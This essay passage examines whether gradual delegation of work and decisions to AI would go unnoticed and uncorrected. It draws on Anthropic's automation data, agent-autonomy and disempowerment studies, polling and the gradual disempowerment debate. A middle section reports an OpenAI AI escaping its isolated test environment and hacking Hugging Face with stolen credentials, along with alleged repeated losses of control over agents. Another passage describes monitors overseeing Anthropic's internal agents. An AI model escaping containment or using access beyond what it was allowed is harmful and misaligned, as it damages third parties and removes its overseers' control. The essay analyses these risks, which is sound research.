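Sudden changes could help narrow the range. Researchers could survey people before and after policy jumps of different sizes, asking what level they regard as normal and whether they have complained to anyone. The smallest jump that produced complaints would give an estimate of θ, and the time those complaints took to fade would give one of τ. If a 20-point jump drew objections for three and a half years and the threshold was 10 points, the adaptation time would be five years. The researchers could then predict how people would react to a slower rise in the same policy,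 and test that prediction. They would also need to ask what people wanted, since complaints can fade because P* has moved.

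## How fast work and decisions are passing to AI, and what users notice

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that people used to handle. To judge whether delegation is growing too slowly for people to notice, researchers first need its speed (v in the model), but it has no obvious unit like a price or a share of income. Its level could be measured in at least four ways: the share of tasks AI does, the share of AI actions that nobody reviews beforehand, the time AI works without anyone stepping in, and the share of AI decisions that nobody could reverse.

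Work and decisions can pass to AI at very different speeds. Suppose an AI system handles 500 of an office's 1,000 weekly invoices, and a clerk approves every payment. A year later it handles 550, and the clerk has switched off the approval step. AI's share of the work has risen by five percentage points, but unreviewed payments have gone from none to 550 a week. The office can still get its money back after most mistakes. But if it has let the other clerks go, it may be unable to take back the work, and a count of irreversible payments wouldn't show that.

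The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an AI agent has, separately from how capable it is. A developer could therefore end the review of millions of actions overnight by changing a default setting, without changing the AI.

### Research and code at one AI company

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

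According to a Chinese news report, 吕's *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (2026), the estimate uses a 0-to-5 scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI. At level 4, where AI leads, people set a broad goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decision. For example, an engineer might give Claude the report of an overnight data failure and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the process and explains what it did. Over 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, where AI collaborates, but none had reached level 5, full autonomy.

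The rise may look more sudden than it was. Work counts toward the 26% only once it crosses the line between collaborating and leading, so steady progress on many tasks at once could produce a jump. Anthropic acknowledges that this line is partly subjective, and its own models did the rating. Nearly two thirds of the work was one level below the line, so a slightly looser interpretation of "leading" could have raised the figure substantially.

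Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* appeared in June 2026, and a securities filing that October put Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90%. But this need not mean a large gain in output. In October 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

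METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees to find out how fast the company's work is going. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase.

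Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of the subject as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

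If the 26% is roughly right, this kind of delegation grew by at least 25 points in six months, or about 50 points a year. With the invented threshold of 10 points and an adaptation time of five years, people who could see a change that fast would complain within three months. Few people outside Anthropic could see it until the company published the figure, so misperception would explain their silence better than slow change would.

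### How long agents work alone

Data on Anthropic's customers show a slower change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Many of these interactions involve Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic measured how long each "turn" lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

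The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually trying longer tasks or trusting the agent more. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled, perhaps because new users gave the agent different work.

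A typical user would have noticed nothing, because the change happened in kinds of turns that most people seldom start. Users also had no launch to object to, as they did when Facebook introduced News Feed.

Users were apparently delegating less than the models could handle. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This is only loosely comparable to how long users let Claude work, because Claude may work much faster than a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR finding that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. If users have been delegating less than they could, delegation could grow quickly for a while without any further progress in AI.

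Anthropic analysed nearly a million separate actions Claude took in software that businesses had built with it, using Claude to judge what each action involved. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But even 0.8% can matter at scale, since it would be eight million out of a billion actions. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

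| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | 80% (reported June 2026) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Typical Claude Code turn | 40 to 55 seconds (late 2025) | About 45 seconds (early 2026) |
| Turn length exceeded by one in a thousand | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
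| Business customers' actions that look irreversible | No earlier figure | 0.8% (early 2026) |

These figures are weak evidence about most workplaces, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the business customers' actions and no other field for more than a few per cent. In government, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) described direct experience of AI-enabled services as still rare. It also cites an estimate that the British state handles about a billion small transactions a year, such as passport renewals, many of which follow standard rules and would suit an AI agent. Delegation could therefore spread far through public administration before it reached any decision people would consider political.

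### What experienced users stop checking

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of their sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

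That is plausible, but the increase in interruptions doesn't show that people supervise as closely as before. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent, so interruptions should rise even if the user catches fewer mistakes overall. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which lead to more interruptions.

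It is also unclear how much individual users changed, because the study compared accounts at different stages. People who disliked the product had presumably left before reaching 750 sessions. The accounts were all opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to trust the agent from the start.

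Data from Anthropic's staff fit the idea of earned trust better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People would be expected to intervene less if the agent needs less help, but they might also have intervened less out of habit. The averages don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

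People were less involved in more complex work. Among business customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. On complex work, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than its users interrupted it, so some of the checking depended on the agent recognising when it was uncertain.

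Anthropic's internal system has gone further. 吕 reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August 2026, passing tasks to one another and correcting each other's errors. They made over a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about 0.002% of them. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers saw roughly 50 of these, or one for every four or five million decisions. Engineers also see the agents' results in their daily work, which is another human check, but no one could have reviewed a meaningful share of the decisions individually.

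### Earned trust, habit or lost attention

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber. This rate alone doesn't show whether they are paying attention. If 70 out of 1,000 requests would cause a problem, a careful user who refuses exactly those 70 has the same approval rate as a careless user who refuses 70 at random. But the careless user approves about 65 of the 70 bad requests.

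Users may be approving more of an agent's requests because they have learned that it is reliable, in which case their preferred level of delegation, P*, has risen for a good reason. They may also be approving out of habit, whatever the agent's recent record. Or they may still mean to check but no longer take in what they are approving, perhaps because there are too many requests, and so misperceive how much they have handed over.

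A researcher could test whether users approve an agent's requests out of earned trust, lost attention or habit by planting harmless errors, with users' consent, and recording which ones they catch. To test for earned trust, the researcher could make the agent less reliable for a week without saying when. Users whose approval depends on the agent's record should start refusing more requests soon after the errors begin, while habitual approvers would change little. Showing users only one request in twenty would test for lost attention, since those who had been overwhelmed should catch far more of the errors they see, and habitual approvers would improve less.

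The researcher would also have to follow the same people from their first session. Otherwise a fall in refusals could mean that the more suspicious users had quit.

### Handing over personal decisions

No test can show whether an AI is right when it tells people whether to leave a partner or what to write to a relative. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from such answers in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations. When they checked classifications against human ratings, over 95% were within one step on a four-step scale.

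They looked for signs of what they called disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The third is closest to delegation. In severe cases, users handed over many decisions in different parts of their lives, and some sent messages Claude had written for them verbatim.

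Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. People therefore seem most likely to hand over their judgement on subjects that programming data don't cover.

Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues studied this in a different set of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long. Their share rose sharply over several months around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For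 instance, as models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have had less reason to rate technical conversations.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues then looked separately at conversations in which harm seemed to have actually happened. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers identified many of these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, a harm they had not recognised.

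Companies use people's preferences to train their models, so if approval rises with dependence, feedback that should correct the product could make it worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will like and help steer training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over. The preference model neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged such answers. That result was less troubling than the raw ratings, but the preference model would not have solved the problem by itself.

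The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether anyone became more dependent over time. Someone who asks Claude to write one difficult message would look much the same in the data as someone who has stopped writing their own messages. Users may also regret a decision months later and never mention it to Claude.

### Why people feel they lose control when government uses AI

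Citizens cannot switch off an AI system that assesses their taxes. Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to delegating such work to AI in a survey experiment with 1,201 people in Britain. Each person read three short scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned them a version in which officials did the work or one in which AI did it with benefits such as greater efficiency. Some of the AI versions added a paragraph about a risk.

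After each scenario, participants said how far they agreed that the country was losing control over important government decisions, and that anonymous forces were making decisions that affected their lives. The average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| What people read | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does routine work and brings benefits | About 4.5 |
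| The same, but government comes to depend on AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but people cannot fully challenge its decisions | 5.36 |
| The same, but its decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |

Even the purely favourable version made people feel less in control, but it raised their trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. Adding any of the three risks lowered trust below the level for human officials. In the version about dependence, 82% of answers were on the "losing control" side of the scale, compared with 45% when officials did the work.

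The answers about how much AI the state should use look thermostatic. Among people who read about human officials, 45% wanted more AI in government, compared with 23% of those who read about AI bringing benefits. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the scenario had largely met the demand. In the model's terms, people thought P had risen, so R fell. When the scenario also mentioned a risk, between 66% and 71% wanted less AI.

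So at least in 2025, many British people had a limit in mind and objected when they thought the government had passed it. But they would probably object less strongly in ordinary life than they did in the experiment. Participants had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds, and many had just read a paragraph about something going wrong. No version described the faults of human officials, who can also be hard to understand or challenge, so some of the effect may be a reaction to bad news about government in general.

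Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success". Early benefits make AI popular, governments use it more widely, and people then discover that they cannot easily understand, challenge or reverse what it does. If they are right, opposition should grow with experience. Opposition to Stockholm's congestion charge faded instead, perhaps partly because the problems people had feared did not occur. But a benefits claimant may not discover how hard a decision is to challenge until they receive a wrong one.

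The experiment cannot settle this, because it measured reactions within minutes and did not compare a gradual introduction with a sudden one. A benefits agency could make that comparison by introducing AI all at once in some offices and in steps in others. Researchers could then ask claimants how much control they felt they had and what share of decisions they thought AI was making, and count appeals against decisions known to be wrong. They could also have staff process some claims by hand to see whether they still can. If staff in the gradual offices had lost that skill and no one had objected, the agency would have become dependent on AI while claimants still thought it could reverse the change.

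## The argument that gradual delegation to AI would never be corrected

A whole society could undergo the same kind of gradual loss as a benefits office whose staff lose a skill before anyone objects. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over one task after another. Their scenario only requires companies, governments and individuals to keep choosing AI wherever it does a job better or more cheaply. It doesn't require a sudden leap in what AI can do or an AI system that plots against anyone.

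### Why people might lose influence

According to Kulveit and colleagues, large institutions serve people partly because they need people. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them reasons to keep the population educated and reasonably content even when nobody demands it. If AI supplied the labour and generated most of the tax revenue, those reasons would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

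They expect a loss of influence in one area to spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby against laws that protect workers. If a government taxed AI companies to support displaced workers, those workers would become more dependent on the government, which would have less need of them.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice their gradual loss of influence to AI and coordinate to stop it, and answer, "Not necessarily." Their main reason is that each institution people might use to resist would be under the same pressure. They also think the loss could be hard to see, because the economy could grow and public services improve while people's influence shrank. In their simplified model, wages rise as AI spreads and collapse only later, so workers would have little reason to complain early on. But they believe people can still intervene,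 and don't claim that correction would never come.

The research on shifting baselines might seem to support that stronger claim. It would need six premises:

1. The public corrects a trend only when it feels a gap between the present and what it regards as normal.
2. Delegation to AI comes in small steps.
3. People's baselines keep up with delegation, so the gap stays below the detection threshold.
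4. People adapt completely and give no weight to how things were at the start.
5. No event makes the total amount of delegation visible.
6. People could still reverse the trend if they felt the gap.

The last premise is that people can reverse the delegation. The argument needs this premise because it attributes continued delegation to people's failure to feel the change. Delegation they couldn't reverse even after objecting would be worse, but it would continue because they depended on AI.

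### Correction that most people never asked for

The thermostat research supports the idea that demand for change depends on what people perceive. But a few people can sometimes correct a trend that most of the public has barely noticed. Europe's privacy regulation began that way. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud until campaigners sued and a court stopped it in 2020.

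*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats organised resistance of this kind as a correction that automated government cannot make on its own. The paper also says such resistance may be rare, because citizens who cannot understand a system may give up and officials tend to see criticism as a challenge to their authority. So correction needs somebody who feels a gap and has a court, regulator or newspaper to take it to, though it may not need the whole public to feel it.

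### How slow delegation would have to be

Small steps toward delegation are easy to find. An office automates another fifty invoices, or a programmer stops approving each of an agent's actions, and neither change seems worth arguing about. But a gradual change on average can hide large changes for individuals. If AI took over another 2% of a country's work every year, everyone might hand over 2% of their job, or one worker in fifty might lose a whole job and notice immediately. Delegation could therefore differ from global warming, which usually doesn't transform anyone's life in a single day.

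Baselines could keep up only if the change were slow enough. With the earlier illustrative threshold of 10 points and adaptation time of five years, the critical rate is 2 points a year. AI's share of a country's work could then rise by 60 points without complaint only if the rise took at least 30 years. If it took ten years, people would object after about two, when the share had risen by 12 points. These numbers are very uncertain. Across the wider range of critical rates, from 0.5 to 8 points a year, the 30-year minimum could be as short as seven and a half years or as long as 120.

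The share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own AI grew at about 50 points a year, far above that range. People would need an adaptation time of about ten weeks or less to get used to this change without ever feeling a 10-point gap. They may get used to snack prices that quickly, but they take longer to get used to the weather. The length of a typical Claude Code turn hardly changed.

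The argument therefore becomes weaker the faster AI advances. Someone who expects AI to do most work within a decade has little reason to think that people will miss the change because it is slow. A better worry would be that institutions cannot respond in time. People might also miss a fast change because a company does not disclose it, but that is a different problem from gradual change.

### Whether people would forget how things were

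Complete adaptation is more plausible for AI than for prices, because few people have a clear starting point to remember. Kulveit and colleagues note that people often have no external reference for judging how well a society serves its members. Bank customers have no record of what share of their bank's decisions people made in 2020, and somebody who starts work in 2030 may never have known an office without AI agents.

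People's preferences could change too. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mainly criticizes the thesis, but it includes the best case Davidson could make for it. In that case, people who profit from AI adopt beliefs that justify handing over more. They choose AI products that play down what they are losing, and they take warnings as personal attacks, so publishing the facts would do little good. Davidson finds this coherent but doubts that culture would change so much, partly because radical changes often happen as older generations die, and he does not expect that here.

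Even a little memory would limit how far the trend could go, as the earlier model showed. Many people also never get used to long-term unemployment or poverty, so if they lost their jobs to delegation, they would probably stay unhappy about it.

Recent public opinion does not suggest that people are adapting quickly to AI either. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans became more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the previous year. This is weak evidence because it covers only one year and is about the environment, not about delegating decisions to AI.

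### A break-in and a lawsuit

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

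An incident like this could disturb the public as slammed doors disturbed Heinzmann's frogs. But it showed people a failure of control, not how much had been delegated to AI. The agents were being tested, not doing a job that people used to do. Somebody who read every report about the break-in would still not know how many decisions AI makes at their hospital or insurance company.

Even the number of failures is in dispute. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents they knew about. If the case goes further, the court may make the company disclose more, so the break-in could indirectly help to reveal the total by giving officials a reason to demand records.

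### What voters were objecting to

AI also became an issue in the American elections of November 2026, mainly because of the data centres that run it. Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Republican and Democratic areas voted in much the same way. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, adds that anger over data centres helped Democrats, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to win races.

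It is harder to tell how much AI mattered to people's choice of candidate. Mills quotes a Republican pollster, Brent Buchanan, who found that only 1% said AI drove their vote, the lowest of any option. Yet Tech Insider's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) reports that 56% cited AI. Both figures could be right if many voters considered AI but hardly any put it first. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two polls. Living costs ranked well above AI as a concern in one, while 72% of people in the other opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

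Many of the objections were practical. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, links the anger to utility bills and fears about jobs. Persily, a law professor quoted by Mills, also mentions water and the environment. Young union members in Michigan worried about starting careers that AI might eliminate. Children's safety came up as a possible starting point for regulation, but none of these polls shows how much it affected votes.

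Some people did talk about control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry because they felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether the centres would increase surveillance. These are campaign professionals' impressions, and a general feeling that life is out of control may have little to do with which decisions AI makes.

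There is stronger evidence that residents oppose data centres over bills and jobs than over loss of control to AI. If they mainly object to higher bills, a developer could win them over by paying for the electricity, and delegation would continue as before. Researchers could test which objection matters more by offering some residents a data centre that cut their bills and others one that did no AI work. If cheaper power removed most of the opposition, loss of control was probably not the main complaint.

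### Crises that crowd out slow problems

A visible event might even make gradual delegation harder to correct. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments prioritise visible crises over slow, structural risks, and that AI systems designed to hold people's attention would strengthen this tendency. Each emergency takes money and experts away from long-term work. As officials lose the ability to question AI recommendations, relying on AI looks more sensible, and their skills decline further. Meanwhile, the systems keep operating on the values people gave them years before.

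In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for challenging AI decisions, combined with rules that reserve attention for important issues, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These dates come from assumptions about a future with far more capable AI, not from observed decline. It is easier to accept the simpler point that a government busy with AI hacking might well neglect to count how many decisions its departments have handed over to AI.

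But slow problems sometimes do get public attention, as the long push for Social Security reform showed, and agencies created in a crisis can outlast public interest in it.

### Critics who expect resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process, such as people resisting technology that threatens them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over its use. People might also act on their fear of very powerful AI and change its development before it exists.

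Jedlička acknowledges that revolts like the machine-breakers' often had only a short-lived direct effect, which weakens the example. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that a strike loses its force once the employer can replace the strikers with AI. But they would still have to explain why resistance would fail in every major country, when the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If so, years without unrest would not show that people had adapted.

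Davidson's main objection is that a slow problem gives people time to study it as it develops and to respond with better knowledge than they have today, perhaps with AI's help. Davidson also expects people who own AI companies and other capital to keep their income and power. The likelier danger would then be a small group taking control of everything, rather than everybody losing control. Davidson guesses that a takeover of this kind, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that works as its developers intended.

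Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. AI that reliably served people's interests might make better decisions than they do and give them more effective control over their lives. If so, there would be nothing to correct. But people can judge whether AI decides better only if they can tell good decisions from bad ones, which becomes harder as they stop making them themselves.

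### Taking the work back

People can delegate to AI without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that this depends on whether they keep a realistic way to restore their influence, such as the right to make the final decision, a replacement for the system, or institutions that can change the arrangement.

People who delegate work to AI could lose their skills. In four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance. A few months afterwards, they found them in only 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall. Kulveit and colleagues also expect students and employers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. That could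 be harder to reverse than one doctor's lack of practice, because a profession that has trained nobody for twenty years may have no teachers left.

Retraining staff could also take longer than public anger lasts, so people might get used to an agency's AI before the agency can work without it.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) suggests that correction might stop partway. In its formal model, a government under pressure installs standardised AI administration, which makes abuse by insiders easier. A later democratic government undoes some of the change but stops once further repairs no longer seem worthwhile, so it never returns to the safer system it would have chosen from scratch. The model shows that this can happen under its assumptions, but it does not measure how often governments behave this way.

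People can also keep formal power without having real power. In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit noted that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has little say over them. Another commenter answered that kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. The example is better evidence that titles can outlast power than that people give up power quietly.

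### A thermostat without a dial

Even if the public noticed every step in delegation to AI, it might have no way to reverse it. Wlezien developed his model for government spending, which Congress can cut in the next budget. The public doesn't vote on whether a bank lets AI assess loans or a software company lets it approve changes to code. Customers can go elsewhere only if some competitor still uses people for the work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that don't.

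The data-centre votes gave people crude control over how much is delegated to AI. A developer can build in another county, and AI in existing data centres can take over more decisions without a new building. Voters have more direct influence over AI in government. People in the British experiment wanted less of it after they read about its risks, and a party could offer to reduce it.

Lawmakers would first have to give people a choice about delegation by private companies. Experience with privacy is somewhat encouraging, since many iPhone owners refused tracking once Apple asked them, and Californians got a stronger privacy law once they could vote on it. Without such a choice, delegation could continue whether it was fast or gradual, because people would be like those who dislike data collection but see no way to stop it.

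### Standards that stay where people put them

If baselines drift, people could write down what they want before the change and compare later conditions with that record. Old records helped revive demand for Australia's oyster reefs. The simplest way is to publish figures regularly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. But a yes-or-no measure could make a stronger impression than a slowly rising line, as it did in the frozen lake example. For instance, an agency might report each year whether its staff could still process a week's claims without AI.

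Written limits go further by defining what level is too high. American law normally requires managers to rebuild an overfished stock within ten years, to a target based on the catch it could sustain rather than on anyone's memory. About fifty stocks have recovered since 2000, although good breeding years probably helped some of them. But a limit can also drift with the thing it is meant to restrain. Since 1960, Congress has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit more than seventy times. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because people will try harder to get around a rule when the activity it forbids is more useful.

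If an arrangement has an expiry date, those who want to keep it have to win a new vote. In 2001 Congress set several new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed them repeatedly and made most of them permanent. But when another deadline came in 2015, two years after Snowden's revelations, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The deadlines had achieved little until an outside event gave legislators a reason to use them. An expiry date also does not guarantee a return to the old level, as Stockholm's vote to keep its congestion charge showed.

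Scheduled reviews don't depend on a scandal. Texas reviews most of its state agencies about every twelve years, and an agency closes unless legislators vote to continue it. They have abolished dozens of agencies since the late 1970s, though some might have closed anyway. Sahoo proposes budgets for long-term work that governments could not divert during a crisis, which would help pay for such reviews.

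No one has shown that any of these measures can restrain a technology as useful as AI. An expiry date would not be credible if switching off the system stopped everyone's benefits. To make it credible, the agency would have to keep enough trained people to do the work and have them do it occasionally.
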